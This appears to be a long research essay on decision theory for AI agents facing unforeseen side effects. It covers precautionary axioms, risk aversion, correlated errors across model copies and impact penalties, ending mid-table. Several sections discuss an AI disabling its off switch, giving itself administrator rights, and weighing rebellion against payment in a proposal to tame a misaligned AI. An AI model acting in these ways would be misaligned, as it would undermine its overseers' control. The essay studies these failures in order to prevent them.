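The representation theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if a value function of a certain form describes them. Let W(f) be the value of an act f after the replacements in axiom 4. Then the value of f is

- W(f) if f has only known outcomes
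- W(f) − [W(m) − W(ℓ)] if f might lead to the bad unforeseen outcome
- W(f) + [W(m) − W(ℓ)] if f might lead only to the good one

In the project example, the incomplete model's outcomes without a study range from −10 to 10. If we measure value by these amounts, an act that might lead to the bad unforeseen outcome loses 20, so its value is always below −10. An agent with these preferences would rather lose 10 for certain than approve the project. This is true even if the agent thinks a surprise is unlikely, as long as the ordinary states in which the bad outcome might occur have a probability above zero, even one in a billion.

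It is hard to think of a real act that couldn't end in something unforeseen and bad. Even if the agent leaves a folder alone, the disk might fill up and crash a booking system that the agent doesn't know about. If deleting, archiving and leaving the folder could all have unforeseen bad outcomes, each loses the same W(m) − W(ℓ), which cancels when the agent compares them. The agent then chooses as if nothing worse than ℓ could happen. Under the most pessimistic attitude to ambiguity that the axioms allow, if a surprise could make every act end badly in every state, all acts are worth ℓ and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

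The axioms therefore justify caution only if the agent dismisses some possible surprises but not others, and they don't specify which to dismiss. The complexity threshold for small worlds is one possible criterion. Acts that could lead to either good or bad surprises also rank low, because the bad outcome determines which group they belong to. An experiment that might lead to an unexpected cure or an unexpected pathogen ranks below the worst known outcome, however much more likely the cure is.

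### Paralysis and missed opportunities

Sunstein (2003) raised a related objection before Grant and Quiggin developed their theory. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* argues that strong versions of the principle lead "in no direction at all". Regulating an activity and leaving it alone both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. Sunstein thinks people find the principle usable only because they ignore some of the risks. For example, they mind losses more than missed gains, worry about dangers that come to mind easily, and wrongly believe that nature is benign.

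Grant and Quiggin's version avoids part of this charge because it excludes only plans that are open to unforeseen harm. Known risks go into the expected-utility calculation as usual. Their version also applies only when there is a secure option, and they accept that without one the principle might rule out everything. This restriction removes the contradiction, but it means the principle offers no guidance when doing nothing could also go badly wrong. For example, stopping isn't a secure option for a self-driving car in the fast lane.

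The secure option may also involve action. Quiggin (2013), in *Carbon pricing and the precautionary principle*, argues that continuing to emit greenhouse gases as usual exposes people to poorly understood climate feedbacks. The cost of cutting emissions is easier to predict. Quiggin estimates that halving energy demand would cost between 1.8% and 4.2% of GDP and thinks a large surprise is unlikely. Stabilising the climate therefore counts as the secure option, even though it means changing what people do. It could still bring some surprises. Quiggin considers what to do if warming releases far more methane than expected, and one of the suggested fallbacks, injecting particles into the stratosphere, might have unforeseen side effects. "Secure" here can only mean better understood than the alternatives, which is a looser standard than the propositions assume.

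Caution can also forgo unforeseen benefits. Suppose the project has a 0.4 chance of the familiar hazard, a 0.4 chance of the unforeseen one, and a 0.2 chance of an unforeseen benefit that makes approval worth 60. Approving without a study is now worth 0.4 × 8 − 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 7.2, so the strong form gives up 7.2 by rejecting the project. If the study would also reveal the benefit, studying first is worth 3.2 + 12 − 1 = 14.2. The modified form deals with much of this objection, provided that the agent can discover unforeseen benefits without committing itself. Quiggin makes a similar point about fossil fuels. If the climate is less sensitive than scientists now believe, people can still burn the fuel later, so the main loss is the delay and some money spent on alternatives.

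Grant and Quiggin recommend the opposite rule when surprises are mostly good. In their example, a funder can pay for a development project with predictable results, worth 0, or for research that appears to be worth less. The funder sets a research budget and picks the best-looking research project as long as its expected loss is within that budget. If the budget is 5 and three research projects have apparent values of −2, −4 and −9, the funder chooses the first. If unforeseen discoveries then add 8, 6 and 4 to the three projects, the chosen project is really worth 6, which is better than the development project. Grant and Quiggin's conditions for the rule are that discoveries are worth at least the budget on average, and that they tend to be worth more for projects that already look better. Both conditions hold in this example, but the funder cannot check them in advance, just as the cautious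 agent cannot check whether its surprises will be bad.

### Giving the unforeseen a probability

Another approach is to add one more outcome to the model, "something I have not thought of", and give it a probability and a utility. The agent can then maximise expected utility as usual and needs no separate principle. The economists Karni and Vierø developed a theory in which agents have beliefs about becoming aware of a new outcome. They also studied *reverse Bayesianism*, a rule under which the possibilities an agent already knew keep their relative probabilities after it discovers a new one. For example, an agent that thinks a folder is three times as likely to hold duplicates as old drafts might discover that it could also hold the only copy of something. If it gives this new possibility a probability of 0.2, duplicates get 0.6 and old drafts get 0.2. The rule, which philosophers including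 Steele and Stefánsson have discussed, seems reasonable unless the discovery is also evidence about the older possibilities. If the agent makes the discovery by learning that the disk belongs to a photographer who never makes backups, it should also think duplicates less likely relative to old drafts.

The probability of a surprise can come from the agent's own record. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, derives such a rule from assumptions about an agent's choices, building on statistical work about how often naturalists discover new species. If the agent has made T observations and k of them were of a kind it had never met before, then

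probability that the next one is new = (αk + θ) / (T + θ)

Here θ sets how strongly the agent initially expects novelty, and α (0 ≤ α < 1) sets how much past novelties raise its expectation of more. After 100 jobs with 10 kinds of result, an agent with θ = 1 and α = 0.5 assigns a probability of 6/101, or about 6%, to the next job producing a new kind of result. With α = 0, the probability is about 1%. The record alone doesn't determine α, which depends on the agent's attitudes. The rule also assumes that the agent collects its observations in the same way each time. This is reasonable while the agent clears one disk after another, but not when it first gets access to the payroll system.

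Even a good estimate of this probability doesn't give the agent a utility for the unforeseen outcome. If the decision-maker in the project example gives "something else" a probability of 0.4 and a utility of x, approval has an expected utility of 4.8 + 0.4x, so they approve unless x is below −12. With a probability of 0.01, they approve unless x is below −792. The choice therefore depends on the utility of an outcome the agent cannot describe. Grant and Quiggin go further and deny that past surprises provide well-defined probabilities. The two approaches can still be combined. An agent with a reliable fallback needs only a rough probability, which Schipper's formula could provide, to know that studying first is better than rejecting the project. The agent still needs some idea of how bad surprises are to know whether the study is worth doing.

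### Are surprises mostly bad?

Grant and Quiggin explain what follows if most surprises are bad, but they don't measure how often surprises are bad. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, give a reason to expect bad surprises where people live and work. Like Amodei and colleagues, they point out that people have already arranged many things there to suit themselves. If someone has put eight of the ten objects on a desk exactly where they want them, moving one at random makes things worse at least 80% of the time.

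Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm. When somebody switches on a robot, it sees only the room's current state. For each set of goals that Alice, the room's user, might have had, the algorithm works out how likely she would have been to leave the room in that state. If Alice could easily have broken a vase and it is still intact, she probably cared about it. The robot then adds these inferred preferences to the reward for its task.

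The algorithm succeeded in five of six tasks set in small simulated rooms. The results show why "all change is bad" would be too simple a rule. In one task, a toy train needed a new battery to keep running, but the robot's reward mentioned only reaching a door. Because one battery was already gone and the train was still running, the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted it to run, and the robot replaced the battery. Two agents with impact penalties treated replacing the battery as a side effect and let the train stop. In another task, an agent penalised for any difference from the initial state broke the train to keep it in the same place.

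The algorithm failed in the sixth task, where the robot broke the vase. The vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. Under either penalty, the robot avoided the vase. It also did so under the algorithm when the algorithm treated Alice's starting point as unknown and so included routes past the vase. An undisturbed object is therefore evidence of what people want only if they had a chance to disturb it. Shah and colleagues also mention the oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there. Removing it would be a disaster, but an algorithm that uses only the results of human choices would not detect its importance.

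The researchers designed these rooms as illustrations, so the rooms aren't evidence of how often real surprises are bad. The argument behind them is also weaker when the present state is itself the problem, as with a disease. Sunstein's warning against assuming that nature is benign applies in such cases.

Proposition 1 depends on the average effect of surprises, so counting the good and bad ones isn't enough. Suppose nine out of ten surprises are worth 5 more than the secure option and the tenth is worth 100 less. Most of them are good, but their average value is −5.5 relative to the secure option. If an agent's usual plan has a modelled value of 2 on the same scale and such surprises replace the expected result half the time, the plan's true value is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 5.5 = −1.75, and the agent would do better to take the secure option.

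## Whether risk aversion helps

A designer who expects bad surprises might make the agent risk-averse. In the disk-space example, this doesn't help an agent that has never considered that the folder might be the only copy, because it still treats deleting the folder as a guaranteed 10 and archiving it as a guaranteed 8.

Risk aversion can even push the agent towards the harmful action. Suppose a faster archiving tool makes archiving worth 12 four times in five, but only 3 when the tool stalls. The average is 10.2, so an agent that maximises expected value archives the folder. A sufficiently risk-averse agent deletes it, because archiving now looks riskier. This could happen whenever a designer has modelled one option in detail and barely looked at the other, since the neglected option will seem less variable.

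### Two theories of risk aversion

The usual way to represent risk aversion is a *concave* utility function, in which each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma gives the example of someone who prefers £100 for certain to a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. If this person's utility is the square root of the amount of money, the certain £100 has a utility of 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 8.7.

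This explanation doesn't cover every case. In another of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. If every life counts equally, saving three people is three times as valuable as saving one, so maximising expected value means taking the gamble. Thoma thinks many people would save the one person, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. They are averse to risk in value itself, which Thoma calls "pure" risk aversion. An AI agent that maximises the expected score of its objective can't have this attitude unless someone builds it in.

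The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* allows for it. We list an option's possible utilities from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting uᵢ or better. Then

REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The agent starts from the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) is below p for every p between 0 and 1, improvements count for less and the agent is risk-averse. In Buchak's running example, r(p) = p², so an even chance has a weight of only 0.25. The rescue gamble then scores 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the centre saves the one person.

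In the disk-space example, deletion scores −90 + 100 × (1 − q)² under this function, where q is the chance of an only copy. The agent switches to archiving once q passes about 1%, whereas an expected-value agent waits until 2%. With the faster but less reliable archiving tool, archiving scores 3 + 0.64 × 9 = 8.76. An agent that doesn't know about only copies scores deletion at 10, so it deletes.

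### Background risk

Buchak's theory accounts for a pattern of choice called the *Allais paradox*. Most people prefer a certain $1 million (option A) to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing (option B). Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory cannot produce both preferences, whatever utilities are assigned to the prizes. Risk-weighted utility can, for example with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. Option A then scores 1 and option B scores 0.9901.

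But a life with an extra million can still go well or badly, so Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve centered on its utility. The standard deviation was 0.2, a fifth of the value of the million. The scores became 0.887 for A and 0.900 for B, so the same theory now recommends B, the gamble.

With r(p) = p², an option's score equals the average of the worse of two independent draws from it, because if one draw has probability p of reaching a given level, both reach it with probability p². For A, the worse of two draws from the bell curve averages about 0.113 below the middle. For B, the two draws come from different prizes about a fifth of the time, and the background then rarely affects which is worse. The background therefore lowers B's score by only about 0.09, and this smaller reduction is enough to reverse the order.

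Thoma and Weisberg tried other functions of the form r(p) = pˣ and found none that restored both preferences at this level of background uncertainty. Halving the standard deviation to 0.1 made it possible to restore both, but a person would then have to be certain, to more than twenty decimal places, that ordinary misfortune would not cancel out the value of the million. Buchak answered them in *Replies to Commentators*, and *No escape from Allais* (Thoma and Weisberg 2019) raised technical and philosophical problems with the answers.

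Expected utility, unlike risk-weighted utility, is partition invariant, so a simplified model gives the same answer as the grand world if its utilities are the right averages. Thoma and Weisberg note that, on plausible assumptions that Buchak accepts, maximisers of risk-weighted utility and of expected utility make nearly the same choices in the grand world. So even a designer who accepts Buchak's theory may get better results if the agent maximises expected utility in its small model.

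### A limit on every theory of risk aversion

Economists have used *stochastic dominance* to find a similar effect that does not depend on Buchak's formula. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of wealth, and a better chance of reaching some level. For example, an even chance of 10 or 20 dominates an even chance of 5 or 20. Anyone who prefers more wealth to less and cares only about the chances of each result should choose the dominant option, however risk-averse they are.

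Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, consider someone who can accept an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10. On its own, the gamble doesn't dominate refusing, because it might lose money. But the person's wealth is already uncertain. Let G(a) be the chance that wealth without the gamble is at most a. If the person accepts, and the gamble is independent of their other wealth, the chance of ending with at most a is

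½ × G(a − 11) + ½ × G(a + 10)

Accepting is dominant if this is never more than G(a). The condition is hardest to meet at very low wealth, where G may curve upwards so steeply that moving up by 10 adds more probability than moving down by 11 removes. Suppose G grows there in proportion to exp(a/S), where a larger S means a thicker lower tail. The condition is then ½ × exp(−11/S) + ½ × exp(10/S) ≤ 1, which holds when S is at least about 110.

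Mu and colleagues' theorem extends this to any bounded gamble X with a positive average and some chance of a loss. They define the gamble's riskiness R as the number for which the average of exp(−X/R) is 1, and measure the background's lower tail by a number S like the one above. Accepting the gamble is dominant if R ≤ S. The table gives the standard deviation of background wealth that is enough to meet this condition. The Laplace and logistic distributions have thicker tails than the normal distribution. The normal column assumes average wealth of $100,000 and a floor of zero.

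| Even-odds gamble | Laplace | Logistic | Normal with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $11 or lose $10 | $156 | $200 | $3,318 |
| Win $110 or lose $100 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |
| Win $550 or lose $500 | $7,784 | $9,983 | $23,525 |

Many people face more background risk than this. Mu and colleagues estimate that $100,000 in an American share-index fund has a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year. Yet in a survey they cite, 71% of a bank's clients, whose median wealth was over $10 million, turned down the $550 gamble. With that much background risk, no theory can explain aversion to small gambles while respecting stochastic dominance and taking the rest of a person's wealth into account, so people who refuse such gambles must be considering them in isolation.

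The result needs the thick lower tail or the floor. Independent background risk never changes the choices of people with constant absolute risk aversion, but they aren't a counterexample. If the tail is thick enough for the theorem to apply to a gamble they would refuse, their expected utility is minus infinity whether they accept or not, so expected utility theory can't rank the two options.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2020) uses a related result to defend stochastic dominance as a general rule of choice. An agent that cares about the total value in the world is very uncertain about that total whatever it does. With enough of this uncertainty, an option with a higher expected value stochastically dominates its rivals, though much less readily when its advantage rests on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. The rule would therefore usually require an agent to maximise expected value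 in ordinary choices, but would let it keep a likely benefit rather than give it up for, say, a 10⁻³⁰ chance of an astronomical one.

An agent that counts everything people care about could therefore be only slightly risk-averse in small, independent decisions. A designer can still make an agent risk-averse about its task alone, but that caution depends on the agent ignoring everything outside the task.

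### When the action changes the background

These dominance results assume that the agent's choice does not change the background and that the gamble is independent of the background. Side effects violate this assumption, as they do in Grant and Quiggin's theorem.

If we count the side effect as part of the gamble, where it belongs, more uncertainty about everything else strengthens the case for archiving. At q = 0.05, archiving averages 8 and deletion averages 5. By Mu and colleagues' condition, archiving dominates deletion if the remaining background has a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of at least 61. This doesn't help an agent that hasn't considered that it might be deleting the only copy, because in its model deletion is better by 2 in every state.

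The harm may also be more likely when other things have gone wrong. If someone loses the $10 exactly when their wealth is already below its median, accepting the gamble raises the chance of ending up very poor, so accepting is not dominant, however large the background risk is. The same is true of deleting a backup that its owner will need only if several other machines have failed. Risk aversion can be reasonable in such cases, but the agent can account for the connection only if it knows the connection exists.

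### One decision or a hundred thousand

Thoma argues that how an AI agent should treat risk depends on whom it acts for, and calls the question of whom it acts for the *moral proxy problem*. A self-driving car might act for its user, who will rarely face a given emergency, or for the designers and regulators, who decide how thousands of cars will act. Users often want caution in a single decision, but Thoma argues that designers should want risk neutrality when they consider all the decisions together.

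If the rescue centre faces its choice a hundred times, always taking the certain option saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Or suppose a car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. A cautious driver might stay in lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such choices, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200 on average, with about a 0.7% chance of more than 250 deaths.

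Tarsney reports a general consensus that long-run arguments for maximising expected value fail, partly because nobody faces an infinite run of gambles. Thoma's version requires only a large finite number of gambles, which the designers of a popular system do face. But Thoma assumes that the gambles are probabilistically independent, and they may not be, because copies of one agent may have the same gaps in their models.

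Suppose copies of the disk-space agent handle 10,000 folders, and each deletion has a 1% chance of destroying the only copy of a folder. If these errors are independent, about 100 deletions go wrong and the total is almost certain to be close to 90,000, compared with 80,000 for archiving everything. Now suppose instead that all the agents use the same tool to find duplicates, and there is a 1% chance that the tool is faulty and every deletion destroys an only copy. The average is still 90,000, but the result is either a gain of 100,000 or a loss of 900,000.

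| Policy for 10,000 folders | Average total | Standard deviation | Average minus half the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive everything | 80,000 | 0 | 80,000 |
| Delete, independent errors | 90,000 | about 1,000 | about 89,500 |
| Delete, one shared error | 90,000 | about 99,500 | about 40,250 |

If the folders share the same error, adding more folders doesn't reduce the 1% chance that deleting does worse than archiving, so the designer in effect faces a single large gamble. A designer who ranks policies by the average minus half the standard deviation would delete if the errors were independent and archive if they were shared. With many folders, even a correlation of about 0.04 between any two errors is enough to make this designer archive.

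Copies of a current language model tend to make similar choices. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, repeatedly asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. They estimated the sure amount at which each model switched between the two options. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, this amount had a standard deviation below 0.04 tokens across repeats of the same prompt. These were simple lotteries, but if copies of a model are as uniform in practical tasks, an error made by one will often be made by all of them.

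Thoma's argument supports risk neutrality towards independent errors, but a designer has more reason for caution about faults that could affect every copy. To be cautious about such a fault, the designer must still give it some probability. Designers can do this better than a single agent because they can compare failures across many users. They can also release a new tool to a few users first, which limits the loss even from a fault that nobody has imagined.

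### Matching the user's attitude to risk

Thoma also gives reasons to let users decide how much risk to take. Reasonable people disagree about this, and a company that sets one level for everyone imposes its own view. It may also be unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make sense only across thousands of cases.

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) make the case for matching an agent's attitude to risk to its user's. They imagine two people who like a popular restaurant equally well and agree that they have an even chance of getting a table. One takes the chance and the other books a duller restaurant. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds couldn't choose correctly for both. Most people are risk-averse to some degree. In experiments by Holt and Laury that the paper cites, 56–81% of participants were risk-averse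 and 13–29% were risk-neutral, depending on the condition.

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish a *proxy agent*, which represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk, from an *off-the-shelf tool*, whose attitude the developer sets to get good results. An assistant that sends emails in someone's name is more like a proxy. An investment assistant that copies a client's dislike of each risky purchase may leave the client with too little money at retirement, so a tool with settings chosen by experts may do better. They also accept that copying has limits, and that a self-driving car, for example, should not copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit.

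These limits are important for side effects because the harm often falls on someone other than the user. A user who enjoys taking chances may risk their own files for a quick clean-up, but that doesn't entitle the agent to risk a colleague's.

Matching a model's risk aversion to a chosen level is becoming technically easier. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single model whose degree of risk aversion can be set each time it runs. Without such a setting, risk attitudes vary widely between models. Mikaelson and colleagues found that most newer models were close to risk-neutral, and that four of the nine they tested made no meaningful distinction between choosing for themselves, for a person and for another AI. Kimi K3 was more risk-averse when choosing for a person, valuing a gamble at 7.76 tokens, compared with 9.60 when choosing for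 itself. A risk-neutral value would be about 9.5.

The models were also more cautious when the stakes were higher. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about gambles worth $10 on average, but would give up about 8% of the average value to avoid one worth $10 million. For Claude Opus 5, the figure rose from about 5% to 15%. A test with small sums may not predict how a model will handle large ones. Training models to be harmless, helpful and honest also seems to make them more risk-averse, which may lead them to pass up worthwhile risks, according to a study of 50 models by Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), *AI as Decision-Maker*.

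Some of what looks like risk aversion in these tests may be a more useful tendency to question the objective. In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, an AI could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of making 80 or 10. It would get 10 if errors in the oversight framework triggered a safety review. Claude Opus 5 chose the 14, although the gamble averaged 45. It explained that the number of unreviewed decisions was the wrong thing to maximise, and that the possible errors were evidence that the framework was unreliable. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were offered a guaranteed 34 instead of 14, compared it with the gamble's average of 45 and took the gamble.

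Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice. If this explanation is accurate, Claude Opus 5 was cautious because it considered consequences that the stated numbers left out. That kind of caution could help with the disk, because an agent that asks what else a deletion might destroy has some chance of discovering that it would delete the only copy. An agent that only compares 10 with 8 has no such chance, however risk-averse it is.

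### Training agents to be risk-averse in resources

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends risk aversion for a different purpose, to make cooperation attractive to an AI that turns out to have the wrong goals. It proposes training AIs to value each additional unit of money, computing power or other resources less than the last. People could then pay a misaligned AI to cooperate instead of trying to seize control.

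The recommended utility function is the one with constant absolute risk aversion, u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. In the main example α is 0.01. Utility can never exceed 1, so a rebellion with a 50% chance of winning the whole universe, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of at most 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It prefers to cooperate if

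0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This holds when x is at least about $394. A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of success would want more than half the universe. Forethought acknowledges that the scheme fails if the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. Too much risk aversion is also dangerous, because an AI with a much higher α would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394.

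Risk aversion works in this example because the AI's model includes the chance that its rebellion will fail. Risk aversion would not protect somebody's only copy of a file if the AI received the same payment for deleting it as for archiving it. The AI's utility from wealth would be the same either way, so risk aversion would give it no reason to prefer either action.

The proposal also depends on whether training with small stakes affects choices about enormous ones, since an AI can't practise with real control of the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to make risk-averse choices when the stakes were low, then tested it on astronomically large ones. Before training, it chose the safe "Cooperate" option about 2% of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to around 70%, and training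 on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%. Adjusting the model's internal activations without retraining it gave 39%. The effect carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, but Zhang and colleagues judge it too inconsistent for a reliable failsafe.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead trained four models to behave as if they had always been given a written description of a risk-averse character, including the utility function with α = 0.01. An agent with exactly this function prefers a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5.

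They then changed the format of the test, for example by asking the model to act through a software tool or by replacing percentages with words such as "likely". On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions chose correctly in 90% and 95% of these cases, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on gambles. On the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger character-trained Gemma model was also too cautious on every question testing whether it would accept a good gamble. In all four models, character training increased the preference for immediate over later rewards, which could be a drawback in an agent whose side effects appear only after its task ends.

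## How impact penalties measure a side effect

Unlike risk aversion, an impact penalty did stop the disk-space agent from deleting the folder, but only because someone had already given deletion an impact of 1 and archiving an impact of 0.1. A working agent has to calculate such numbers itself, for actions that nobody has scored in advance. Most proposals use the same general form:

total reward = R(s, a) − λ × d(s_new; s_base)

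R(s, a) is the reward for the task, λ is the penalty weight and s_new is the state after the action. The *baseline*, s_base, is the state the agent measures change against, and the *deviation measure*, d, is the formula for how far s_new is from s_base.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains why its method subtracts a penalty for irreversible changes instead of forbidding them. An agent that crosses a room should not break a vase, but an agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, and a ban would rule out both. Suppose each breakage carries a weighted penalty of 5, walking through the vase saves time worth 1 unit of reward, and the omelette is worth 50. The agent then walks around the vase and breaks the eggs.

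### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. Suppose the disk-space agent starts at nine o'clock and a colleague saves a spreadsheet at ten. The disk now differs from the baseline even though the agent has done nothing, so the agent can lower its penalty by deleting the spreadsheet. Researchers call it *interference* when an agent prevents or reverses changes that people or natural processes make.

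The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. Armstrong and Levinstein used an early version, a comparison with a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. The colleague's spreadsheet exists in this baseline too, so the agent has no reason to remove it. But the baseline creates a different problem, called *offsetting*. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, where it would otherwise fall off the end and break. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. If the penalty is 2 points per step and 15 steps remain, leaving the vase safe loses the agent 30 points. The agent can avoid most of this penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan gave the example of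 an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as the cancer would have killed.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent this. At each step, the agent compares the result of its action with that of doing nothing at that step only. The penalty for moving the vase applies once, when the agent earns the reward, and the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back.

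| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world when the agent began | interference |
| Inaction | the world if the agent had never acted | offsetting |
| Stepwise inaction | the world if the agent had skipped its latest action | delayed effects, and no credit for cleaning up |

Delayed effects are a problem because the stepwise baseline moves along with the agent. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. When it finally breaks, it was already on the belt before the agent's latest action, so it breaks in the baseline too. The agent therefore needs a *rollout*, a simulation of what happens if it does nothing from now on. It runs one rollout from the state after its action and one from the baseline, and compares them. Turner and colleagues compare the two at a single later step. Krakovna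 and colleagues use every later step, with nearer ones counting more. If V(s) is some measure of how good a state is, they replace it with

(1 − γ) × [V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

where s₀ is the state in which the rollout begins and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow if the agent does nothing.

Rollouts don't solve the other problem in the table. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The rollout penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door, even if it plans to close the door behind it. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the new baseline. Closing the door would then count as another change, so the agent leaves it open.

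*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) distinguishes the two cases by their relation to the task. The agent should close the door because opening it was a means to the task, but it should leave the vase on the conveyor belt intact because the intact vase is a consequence of the task. If a designer has a causal graph of the environment, the penalty could protect everything that the goal state causes and let the agent undo the rest. Many tasks have no single goal state, though, and the paper does not resolve those cases. Filan suggested two similar distinctions on AXRP, between means and ends and between the wind and people. Turner expected both to become messy and to leave loopholes in unusual cases.

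Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent drives a car along a winding road, where letting go of the wheel at any moment leads to a crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. Continuing to follow the road would be a better default, but a designer has to work out such a default for each task.

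### Choosing a deviation measure

Several measures depend on *reachability*, which is how easily the agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of y from x as

R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach y. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, the number of steps stops mattering and the measure records only whether the agent can get there.

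*Unreachability* asks how hard it would be to return to the baseline:

d = 1 − R(s_new; s_base)

This penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so it gives an agent that has to break one vase no reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

*Relative reachability* instead asks how many states the agent can no longer reach, or can reach only more slowly. For each state x, it takes the loss of reachability compared with the baseline, and averages this over all states:

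d = average over x of max(R(s_base; x) − R(s_new; x), 0)

Suppose a room holds ten vases, each intact or broken, and nothing else matters. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements, and while all the vases are intact the agent could bring about any of them. With γ = 1, breaking one vase makes half the arrangements unreachable, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking all ten gives about 0.999. The first vase therefore adds 0.5 to the deviation, while the tenth adds only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, which could correct this.

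The third measure uses *attainable utility*, which is how well a given goal could still be achieved from the present state. The designer picks some *auxiliary goals*, which the agent does not pursue but uses to measure its impact. If V_g(s) is the attainable utility of goal g in state s, then

d = average over g of |V_g(s_base) − V_g(s_new)|

If each vase has an auxiliary goal worth 1 while the vase is intact, every broken vase adds 0.1 to the attainable utility penalty. Relative reachability is close to a special case of attainable utility, with one goal for reaching each state and only the losses counted. Calculating relative reachability takes a lot of computation, because even the 1,024 arrangements of vases form about a million pairs. With attainable utility, the agent needs one set of Q-values for each auxiliary goal.

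### Losses or all changes

The absolute value bars in the last formula mean that gains in attainable utility count as impact, just as losses do. Turner and colleagues penalize gains because people must be able to correct the agent, even though nobody would mind if it became better able to do what people want. Suppose someone is about to switch the agent off. If it does nothing, it will no longer be able to achieve any auxiliary goal. Disabling the switch would let it still achieve all of them, which is a large gain, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

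The same reasoning applies if the disk-space agent gives itself administrator rights, which make almost every goal easier. Turner's earlier forum post *Towards a New Impact Measure* uses such cases to connect impact with power. Spending resources on one goal makes others harder to achieve, while gaining general-purpose abilities makes most goals easier, and the post counts both as impact.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains can discourage an agent from making desirable changes. Some researchers prefer to count only losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), for example, uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative changes.

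### Tests on conveyor belts

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of these choices in small grid environments. In a revised version of their paper, they compared their own measure, relative reachability, with unreachability and attainable utility under each of the three baselines. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. A hidden score measured how well the agents did what the designers wanted, with 0 for the unsafe behaviour and 1 for the best result.

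In the Sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square. Knocking the dish off the belt doesn't change how fast the agent can get there. The Vase test is the belt example above, with a reward of 50 for rescuing the vase. In the Box test, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box irreversibly into a corner, or a slightly longer one by pushing it to the side.

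| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
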